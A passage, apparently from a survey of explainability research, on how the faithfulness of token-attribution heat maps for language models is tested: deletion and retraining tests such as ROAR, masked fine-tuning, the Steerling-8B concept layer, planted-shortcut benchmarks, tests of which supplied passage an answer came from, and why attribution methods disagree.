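$$\frac{\int_0^1 \bigl[b(r) - p(r)\bigr]\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl[b(r) - b(1)\bigr]\,dr}.$$

It is 0% for a heat map that does no better than chance, and 100% for one that wipes out all the useful information at the first step. These are some of the results, for a BiLSTM with attention and for RoBERTa:

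| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
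| bAbI-3 (questions about artificial stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is the most faithful for every task and model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients is worse than chance for the BiLSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. On bAbI-3 it is worse than chance for RoBERTa, although that score is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about −77 to −10). Integrated Gradients also takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that it is rarely worth the extra computation. They recommend measuring faithfulness separately for each task and model.

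Attention weights do surprisingly well here, given the criticism they received in 2019. But a heat map scores well on ROAR whenever deleting the words it highlights removes information about the label, and Wiegreffe and Pinter had already shown that a BiLSTM's attention tends to fall on informative words. A good score therefore doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on those words.

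### The retrained model is a different model

Suppose a faulty classifier classifies reviews by their full stops, and a heat map correctly highlights the full stops. Masking them and retraining would hardly affect accuracy, because the new model would learn from the words. ROAR would therefore give this correct heat map a poor score. Conversely, a list of sentiment words copied from a dictionary would probably score well on film reviews, even though the list doesn't depend on the classifier at all.

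Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model isn't the original one, but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This inference is reasonable if the original model learned to use the informative parts of its input, but people often want an explanation to find out whether it did. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR on images, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset. Madsen and colleagues likewise say that their version evaluates a type of model on a task, not any particular trained copy.

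*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a heat map can score better after losing information about the model. In the paper's proof, an input consists of two coin flips and the label is the first flip. One model's heat map points to the first flip and another's points to the second. If both are replaced with a heat map that always points to the first flip, the new map reveals nothing about which model it came from. But a model retrained with the first flip deleted can do no better than chance, so the new map gets the best possible ROAR score.

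Something similar happens with real images. Blurring a heat map can't add information about the classifier, since blurring doesn't use the classifier. Yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another in 76. Song and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the deleted area. On a set of bird photographs, deleting half the pixels as one random rectangle reduced accuracy after retraining to 28%, compared with 71% for scattered random pixels. They did not test text, where blurring would spread scores to neighbouring words, but the coin-flip argument doesn't depend on the kind of input.

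The deletions can also reveal the label. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In text, if we mask "bad" in negative reviews because the heat maps highlight it, any review where "bad" is still visible is probably positive. Accuracy can then rise as we mask more words, which makes a heat map look less faithful than it is.

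### Masking during fine-tuning

The second approach avoids retraining for each test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, start from RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in masked words. That training doesn't prepare a model well enough for a deletion test, because it usually masks only about 15% of the tokens, and the model may lose what it learned about the mask token during fine-tuning (further training on a task). Madsen and colleagues therefore add masking to the fine-tuning. They leave half the texts in each batch intact. For each remaining text, they draw a random masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random.

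It is worth spelling out what the model learns from this. Let $x_S$ be a text in which only the words in $S$ are visible. Because the masks fall at random, the usual training loss is lowest when the model's output is

$$f(x_S) = P(y \mid x_S),$$

the probability of label $y$ given only the visible words. To the extent that training succeeds, a mask therefore means that the word is unknown. Masking "hate" shows how much "hate" adds to what the rest of the review already reveals. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the output for masked text up to chance.

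Madsen and colleagues tested the training on 16 datasets. Accuracy on ordinary text didn't fall, though training took about twice as many passes through the data and some runs of the larger RoBERTa on artificial tasks were unstable. When every token is masked, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. The models trained this way did, while models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

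Madsen and colleagues also ran MaSF, a statistical test of the model's internal values. It records which values are normal for randomly masked validation texts, then calculates how unusual the values are for a test text. Masking based on attribution scores selects words less evenly than random masking does, so they repeated the test for each attribution method. Only the models fine-tuned with masks passed consistently. A few datasets failed when every token was masked, which they attribute to the shortage of such texts in the validation data. Passing means that the test found no evidence that masked texts are unfamiliar to the model, which doesn't prove that they are familiar.

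The deletion test then works like Recursive ROAR without the retraining: mask the top tokens, recompute the heat map, and mask some more. It always examines the same model. These are some of the scores for RoBERTa-base:

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Leave-one-out, ignoring the sign | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, with the sign | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, with the sign | 171.3 | 136.0 |
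| Search for the best ranking | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Scores can exceed 100% because a method that keeps the sign of each word's importance can first mask the words that support the correct label. If "hate" is masked and "interesting" remains, the model predicts the wrong label, which is worse than its performance with every word masked.

Leave-one-out and the search do best partly because they use masking themselves, the same match between method and test that Ju and colleagues criticised. The match is less of a problem here because the effect of masking now has a clear meaning, so it is useful to know which method predicts it best. But the experiment doesn't show that masked fine-tuning made the heat maps more faithful, since the ordinary models have no valid score for comparison. The experiment also measures only outputs, so it can't distinguish models that differ only internally.

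### The case for interpretable models

Some researchers would go further and stop explaining ordinary neural networks altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should do this when the stakes are high. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes her view that only models designed to be explained can be explained, so it is too risky to base important decisions on any others. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to perform worse.

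One reply is that lenders and insurers usually lack the expertise to build their own interpretable networks, so they choose between ready-made language models and simple models, such as decision trees, that can't compete with them. Another is that designers often make only part of a network interpretable. A neural module network, for example, answers a question by running a short readable program such as "find, filter, take the largest number", but each step is itself a neural network that may not do what its name suggests. The attention layer in a BiLSTM had the same weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg had cases like these in mind when they warned that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs checking.

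Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues think that both camps have had few successes, and propose training ordinary networks with explanation in mind. Their examples include masked fine-tuning and optimising a model until a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. They warn that new approaches bring new arguments for faithfulness, and that nobody has yet learned to spot the flaws in these arguments. Some early systems trained a network that selected the important words together with one that made the prediction. The selecting network learned to encode the answer in its choice of words, so its selections no longer explained the prediction.

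### Steerling-8B

The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Madsen and colleagues trained it on masked text from the start, and it also generates text by filling in masked positions, in blocks of 64 tokens. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which sells this approach and offers the model through a product called Clarity, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

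The Guide Labs team define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token or changing an internal variable. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: the change it predicts in the raw score $\ell_y$ of an output token $y$ has to match the change that actually occurs, within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell_y}| \le \xi.$$

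The second is validity, which requires the interventions to be of a kind the model was trained on. This is easier to check than whether an explanation represents the model's "true process", but it guarantees nothing about interventions outside the stated set.

Between the transformer and the output, Steerling has a layer of concepts. The team used another model to label the training text with over 33,000 named concepts, which range from broad themes such as politics to narrower topics such as Mediterranean cuisine. At each position, the layer estimates how active each named concept is, from 0 to 1, and multiplies this activity $k_i$ by a learned vector $K_i$. It does the same for about three times as many unnamed concepts, with activities $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$. Whatever is left of the hidden state $h$ is the residual $\varepsilon$. With $W_y$ for the output weights of token $y$, the raw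 score is

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Suppose "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activity of 0.9 and its vector contributes 2 points to the score of "olive" at full activity (both numbers are invented). The concept then adds 1.8 to the score, and deleting its term lowers the score by exactly 1.8.

The sum is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever remains, so it would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. The team recognise that a large residual would make the breakdown uninformative, and they train the model to keep it small. By their measure, concepts account for 0.876 of the total size of the contributions in the base model, and 0.893 after they trained it to follow instructions. These figures include the unnamed concepts, so they don't measure how much of a prediction the readable labels explain.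 Dropping the residual altogether would have raised the share to 1 by construction, but the model lost too much capability without it.

The labels may also be incomplete. The team point out that a variable called "sports" might also carry information about gender, in which case the arithmetic would still be correct but the label would mislead the reader. The team asked a language model to rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes most, and the average rating was 3.81 out of 5. Training the model being studied to follow instructions also increased their measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts from 1.546 to 2.863.

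Steerling's first round of training shows why validity matters. The team tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its hidden states at earlier layers, but about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. The team attributes this to the lack of such interventions in training, and added short training phases that included them. Steering then improved from 1.07 to 1.25 on a 0-to-2 scale of how clearly the text expressed the concept.

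The team use Integrated Gradients to score input tokens, with the mask as the baseline. The model seems to have been trained only on the two ends of the path from mask to token, though they describe the path itself as one it was trained on. In the training they describe, each position holds either a token or a mask, never a blend. The four interpretability measures they report all concern the concept layer, so they don't show whether the token scores predict the effect of masking.

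Steerling averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 10% below the average of six models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train. It beats Llama 2 (48.2) and trails OLMo 2 (67.3). After instruction training the gap is wider, with Steerling scoring 33.6, roughly a quarter below the average of about 45 for five such models. The comparison models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far behind today's best. The team's comparison of smaller models trained with and without the concept layer is a better guide to how much interpretability lowers performance. The gap between those models didn't grow as the team increased the computing power a thousandfold.

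### Below the concept layer

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Nearly everything beneath it is an ordinary transformer, which computes the hidden state from which the layer reads its concepts. The sum can show that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of "olive", but not why that concept was active. If a similar model refused a loan application because of a concept called "unreliable payer", the network below might have activated that concept because of missed payments or the applicant's postcode. To find out which, an auditor would need a faithful attribution to the input tokens or a way to follow the computation through the transformer.

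The Steerling team write that inherent interpretability is a guarantee for specified questions and "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". This falls short of what Rudin asked for, because Steerling still has most of a language model beneath its concepts, unlike a small decision tree, whose rules are the whole model.

Neither approach can be applied to an existing model without changing it. Anyone who can already fine-tune a model like RoBERTa can do masked fine-tuning, then use and explain the new version. Most current language models predict the next token and were never trained to handle masks. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest training them to do so, or stating in the model's instructions that some words have been redacted, but leave both ideas to future work. The Guide Labs team expect their recipe to give weaker guarantees when it starts from a finished model, because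 fine-tuning has to rearrange what the model has already learned. If a bank's model refused someone a loan last year, fine-tuning it now would produce a different model, and an explanation of that model might not explain the refusal.

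## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

Even fair deletion tests leave researchers to infer which words an ordinary model relied on. Researchers can avoid that inference by planting a clue in the training data, checking that the trained model relies on it, and then checking whether the clue appears in an explanation of the model's output.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows why a developer might want a test whose right explanation is known. In one film-review sentence, the size of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a score in between. A developer who suspects that the model judges films by who is in them can't tell from these scores whether it does.

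### Planting a shortcut

Classifiers do learn such shortcuts from real data. BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues built artificial versions from new tokens, #0 and #1, that never occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same rule, but it applies only if a third special token is also in the text.
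- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To plant a shortcut, they copied a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These copies made the training data 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would be a poor predictor of the label.

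They trained BERT and a BiLSTM on SST-2, on IMDb and on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To check that the models had learned the rule, they used a test set in which every text contained a shortcut that alone determined the label. Models trained with the planted examples scored at least 99.7% on it, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average.

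This check is weaker for the token-in-context rule. Every text in the test set contains the whole shortcut, so a model whose output depended on #0 but not on the third token would also score 100%. The single tokens in the training data make such a model less likely, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out.

### Which methods find it

Bastings and colleagues score a heat map by precision. If the shortcut has $k$ tokens, precision is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to it. These are some of the results, in percent:

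| Model and method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: order | IMDb: single | IMDb: context | IMDb: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: gradient, length | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 96 |
| BERT: gradient, mean | 41 | 44 | 42 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| BERT: gradient times input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| BERT: Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 71 | 58 | 71 | 99 | 62 | 61 |
| BERT: LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 | 99 | 77 | 71 |
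| BiLSTM: gradient, length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| BiLSTM: gradient times input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
| BiLSTM: Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 72 | 83 | 99 | 67 | 80 |
| BiLSTM: LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 66 | 80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A token's embedding in BERT has 768 coordinates, so its gradient is a list of 768 numbers $g_1, \dots, g_{768}$, and someone has to turn the list into one score. Two common choices are the length and the mean:

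$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_d g_d^2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{768}\sum_d g_d.$$

Positive and negative numbers cancel in the mean. A gradient of (3, −3), for example, has a length of about 4.2 but a mean of zero. For BERT, the method finds nearly every planted token when it uses the length, but fewer than half when it uses the mean. Another research group had used the mean and found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the mean, but their own runs with it reached 41%, so something else probably contributed.

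For BERT with the single-token rule on SST-2, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to the mask token raised precision from 29% to 71%. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score then lowered it to 48%. LIME did better replacing words with BERT's "unknown word" token than with the mask token, probably because ordinary fine-tuning never uses the mask. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 in Integrated Gradients made almost no difference.

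The gradient's length, the best method for BERT, finds only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts when applied to the BiLSTM. Both tokens evidently affect the BiLSTM's output, because gradient times input found 92% of the ordered-pair tokens in the same network. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds to the previous hidden state instead of replacing it.

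They advise using the gradient's length to look for simple token combinations in BERT, which is narrower than recommending it as the most faithful method. The length has no sign, so it doesn't show which label a token supports. Each result also comes from a single training run. On ordinary film reviews, Recursive ROAR had ranked Integrated Gradients above the plain gradient for RoBERTa.

### Making the clue necessary

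A clue planted in the data is the right explanation only if the model uses it. *AttributionLab* (2023) argues that a correlation in the data gives "no guarantee" that the network will base its predictions on it, and instead builds networks with hand-set weights. Setting the weights by hand removes this doubt, but it means that the method is not tested on trained networks.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) identifies a published case of this problem. In a dataset of dog and bird photographs, the background always matched the animal, and its creators held that a correct heat map should mark only the background. But a model trained on the photographs was also highly accurate when given only the animals, so a heat map that marked the animal might have been right.

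Their remedy is to spoil the original evidence first. They keep each example's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a clue that matches the new label. With two labels, the expected accuracy of any model that ignores the clue is at most

$$\max(r,\, 1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ this is a coin toss, so a model that gets nearly everything right must be using the clue. If a text contains several copies of the clue, though, the model need not use all of them.

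For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A BiLSTM with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, with an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs. The attention heat map therefore barely marks the only words that are useful for the task. The attention layer may have picked up the articles' information from neighbouring hidden states, but anyone who reads the weights as scores for words will miss the rule.

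A model can also rely on something being absent. If a special token appears only in positive texts, the model may treat "negative" as the default, and a negative text then contains no token to highlight. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested a related case inside GPT-2 Small. They used attribution to score features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's inner state as a few active features out of a large set. They tested it on pairs of texts that differed by a known insertion or deletion of sentiment. Attribution scored 0.792 at finding inserted sentiment but 0.520 at finding deleted sentiment, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

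Methods can also be tested on data that contain no signal. *Explanation Bias is a Product* trains BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign, on random strings of 20 punctuation marks or common words with random labels. No position is informative, so over many strings the top-scoring token should fall equally often at each of the 20 positions. On strings of commas and full stops, the plain gradient's distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. A network trained on noise may still favour some positions, but both methods were explaining the same networks, so at least part of the difference comes from the methods. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, so they did not reveal the uneven spread.

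### Which passage did the answer come from?

Planting a clue in the training data produces a new model, so the result may not apply to the model people use. If a model answers questions about supplied text, researchers can plant the clue in that text without changing the model. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether highlights show what a model drew on.

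They first ask the model a question with no supporting text, to learn what it answers from memory. Then they supply passages that give other answers, many of them false. For the question of where Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters, the model's own answer is Newport. The four scenarios are:

| Scenario | Passages supplied | Answers that reveal the source |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club is in Ankara | Ankara (passage) or Newport (memory) |
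| Irrelevant | A wrestling company is in Santiago | Santiago (passage) or Newport (memory) |
| Double-conflicting | The club is in Ankara; the club is in Calgary | Ankara (first) or Calgary (second) |
| Mixed | The wrestling company is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara | Santiago (first) or Ankara (second) |

Sun and colleagues ran these tests on four datasets and five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5-7B. They compared leave-one-out (with padding in place of the omitted word), Integrated Gradients, the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight.

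MechLight looks for the attention head that did most to favour the given answer over its rival. Each head $h$ in layer $l$ adds a vector $r^{(l,h)}$ to the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. Multiplying that vector by the output weights $W_a$ of an answer $a$ shows how much the head directly adds to that answer's raw score. If the model answered "Ankara", the head's score is

$$S^{(l,h)} = W_{\text{Ankara}} \cdot r^{(l,h)} - W_{\text{Newport}} \cdot r^{(l,h)}.$$

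Suppose one head adds 3 points to both answers, and another adds 2 to "Ankara" and 0.5 to "Newport" (these numbers are invented). MechLight scores each head by the difference, so the first gets 0 and the second 1.5. The second ranks higher because it helped decide between the answers. The highlights are the attention weights of the highest-scoring head when the model answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may cancel what a head adds, and that attention weights don't guarantee a causal effect.

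### Finding the word but not the source

One of their scores measures how much the five highest attribution scores reveal about the source of the answer. With $Y$ for the source and $X$ for the five scores, it is

$$\frac{I(Y; X)}{H(Y)},$$

the share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that disappears once $X$ is known. In the conflicting scenario, leave-one-out typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. MechLight removed 16.5%, and Integrated Gradients and last-layer attention only about 9%. With two passages, MechLight did best at showing which one the model had used, but it removed only 24.9% of the uncertainty.

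Integrated Gradients did much better at finding the answer word. This was measured by the average of 1/rank, so always ranking the answer word first would score 1, and always ranking it third would score 0.33. For a single conflicting passage, the typical scores were 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for Integrated Gradients, 0.175 for leave-one-out and 0.147 for last-layer attention. Integrated Gradients often marks "Ankara" when the model answers "Ankara". Its weakness is that its scores for the passage look much the same when the model ignores the passage and answers "Newport".

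MechLight performs best overall, but it has an advantage in this comparison. It receives both candidate answers, while the other methods receive only the one being explained. It also chooses an attention head that favours the passage when the model used the passage, and one that favours memory when the model used memory, so the method itself produces some of the difference between the two sets of highlights. Outside a controlled test, someone would have to supply the rival answer.

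Every method got worse as passages got longer, although the longest datasets averaged only 16 to 19 times the length of the shortest, which consists of one-line statements about capital cities. With two long passages, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the second, while the two attention-based methods tended to favour the first. Swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern. Sun and colleagues can't say how much of this comes from the models and how much from the methods. But they know which passage supplied each answer, so a heat map that favours the other passage is misleading either way.

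Deletion scores would have predicted these results poorly. On the capital-city questions with one passage, last-layer attention had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods for Qwen2.5-7B but the worst for Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size.

The standard of correctness is also imperfect. In the Newport example, the passage about Ankara describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales", and the question also contains the word "Newport". A model that gives that answer may have copied it instead of remembering it. A similar doubt applies to the failures that the researchers examined by hand, in which the model copied the answer from the passage but none of the five top tokens was the answer. Many of these heat maps marked names near the answer or words in the question. Those tokens may well have mattered, because the model has to match the question to the right sentence, though highlights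 on "the" or a full stop are harder to justify.

### Subtler clues and larger models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticize earlier planted tests for covering only extreme cases. They used actors' names as the clue, as in the "eastwood" problem. In one training set of film reviews for GPT-2, a chosen name appeared only in negative reviews, and such planted names occurred in 0.3% of the data. When they inserted that name into positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. At a frequency of 0.1%, a name still had a noticeable effect even if a fifth of its reviews had the opposite label.

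They then checked how well each method's scores separated the planted name from random names. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients, which fits the BERT results. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, matched LIME with one run of the model instead of 3,000. Like MechLight, it selects attention heads by their direct effect on the answer. But it multiplies each attention weight by the label information the head would pick up at that token, so a token that gets attention but carries no such information scores low. The researchers developed it by studying how GPT-2 handles these names and leave open whether it works for other kinds of shortcut.

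Other papers use known evidence to test attribution on larger or newer models. *AttnTrace* (2025) hides malicious instructions in long inputs to models as large as Llama-3.1-70B and tests whether attribution finds them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) joins a passage that contains the answer to an irrelevant one, then measures how much of the attribution falls on the right passage. This setup alone doesn't show that the model needed the passage, because the questions come from a science quiz dataset and the model may have learned the answers in training. Sun and colleagues address this problem by using passages that contradict what the model learned.

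### What a correct highlight leaves out

The main advantage of these tests is that nobody has to decide which words ought to matter. Sarpong and Commey value the protocol of Bastings and colleagues because it supplies a controlled ground truth about what the model relies on, which human annotations can't. It also avoids the circularity of deletion scores, which grade one attribution method by another.

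However, a planted rule is usually much simpler than what a model does with an ordinary review. When one new token settles the label, the model doesn't have to weigh negation, irony and many other weak clues. Success on one planted rule doesn't reliably carry over even to another. For the BiLSTM on IMDb, gradient times input found the token every time when the rule used one, but only 35% of the tokens when it used two. Failure is more informative, because there is no obvious reason to trust a method on harder cases if it misses the only useful token in a text. Even so, a failure applies only to the model and the version of the method tested, as the two ways of summarising BERT's gradient show.

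A perfect score also doesn't show what rule the model follows. A heat map that highlights only #0 and #1 could look the same whether the model counts them, checks that both are present, or reads their order. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that highlights don't reveal the model's logic or how its inputs interact. To learn how GPT-2 used the actors' names, Eshuijs and colleagues had to study its internals. They copied internal values from one run to another and found that early layers retrieved information about the name, which a few late attention heads then used to shift the output towards one label. Disabling those heads cut the damage done by misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6.

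Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model, in which developers train a similar model that must use a known clue and check that the chosen method finds it. This is sensible, and it takes little compute for a small classifier. But it tests the method only on the kinds of clue that developers thought of planting, and they use heat maps partly to find kinds they didn't think of.

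## Why methods disagree and what theorems say about their limits

Developers explaining a model in actual use have no planted clue to check an explanation against, so many run several methods and see whether the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict.

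### How far the methods disagree

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured how much explanation methods disagree on text, and this work led them to reject agreement between methods as a test of attention weights. They ranked the words of 500 texts from each of five datasets with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, and two versions of SHAP, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP estimates Shapley values using Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP estimates them using DeepLIFT.

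Leaving out each SHAP version's comparison with its parent method, Kendall's $\tau$ between these rankings averaged 0.43 for a BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. At 0.11, two methods put only about 56% of word pairs in the same order, barely more than chance. These are the figures for the film-review sentences of SST-2:

| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
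| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The last row is the most damaging because Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to estimate the same quantity, yet their rankings for DistilBERT are almost unrelated. Noise from unimportant words can't be the whole explanation, since other pairs of methods reach 0.45 to 0.50 on the same sentences. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two methods aren't interchangeable, but at least one probably estimates the Shapley values poorly.

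Some of the disagreement comes from how it is measured. In one example from *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), nearly all the heat maps of a review highlight the word "technically", but the average rank correlation ($\tau$) between them is 0.01. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) attributes part of the problem to words of roughly equal importance, whose ranks change a lot when their scores change a little. However, Neely and colleagues also tried a correlation that uses the scores instead of the ranks and got similar results.

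Krishna and colleagues based their measures on what the data scientists considered a disagreement. All but one of the 25 thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. They cared more about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. The simplest measure is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

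$$\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations, rank agreement only if it has the same position, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. Suppose one explanation of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" ranks "hate", "interesting" and "movie" highest, in that order, and another ranks "interesting", "hate" and "plot" highest. Their feature agreement is 2/3 because they share two of their top three words, but their rank agreement is 0 because neither shared word has the same position in both. Two further measures compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user selects.

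For a recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each explanation method ranked highest, a quarter of the average text. Plain gradients and gradient times input had a feature agreement (the share of top words in common) of 0.61, against the 0.25 that two random rankings would give. Rank agreement, which also requires shared words to have the same rank, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings. The paper describes this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, which is too harsh because a word that one method ranks third and another fourth also counts as a disagreement.

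### How people choose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a network's predictions of defendants' risk of reoffending. About half of the participants were from universities. When the explanations conflicted, participants could pick one or neither. They picked KernelSHAP, the sampled version of SHAP, 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time.

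About a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared. In another third, participants said the explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows which explanation describes the network, and choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations. Neely and colleagues still recommend checking whether explanations match human intuition for the case at hand, alongside other tests.

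Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 practitioners who had met such conflicts in their own work (86%) resolved them with arbitrary rules or didn't know how to. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, and five had no method. The other two proposed measuring fidelity.

### Eight methods, one recipe

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason for the disagreement. They show that eight common methods all fit a simple function $g$, here a weighted sum of the features, to the model $f$ around an input $x_0$:

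$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple functions allowed. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ determines which changes $\xi$ the method makes to the input, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ misses $f$ on the changed inputs. The weights in $g^*$ are the attribution scores. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

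| Method | Changes to the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add noise, in the limit of no noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | Add noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Add noise of a fixed size | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scale the input by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scale the input by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
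| LIME | Remove random features, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Remove random features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | Take one feature at a time | Outputs |

These choices matter even for a model that anyone can read. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$. The gradient gives 3 and 0.5, which ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give 3 and 5, which ranks $x_2$ first. Both rankings are correct, because $x_1$ has more effect per unit but $x_2$ contributes more to this output. Krishna and colleagues found the same split in trained networks on tabular data. Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other.

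If the function is curved, the size of the neighbourhood also affects the explanation. For example, $f(x) = x - 5x^2$ has slope 1 at $x = 0$, so judging by the gradient, increasing $x$ raises the output. A step to 0.1 does raise it, to 0.05, but the output is back at 0 when $x = 0.2$ and has fallen to −0.4 when $x = 0.4$. The average slope between 0 and 0.4 is −1, so the line that best matches the slopes over this range falls, while the line that best matches the slope at 0 rises.

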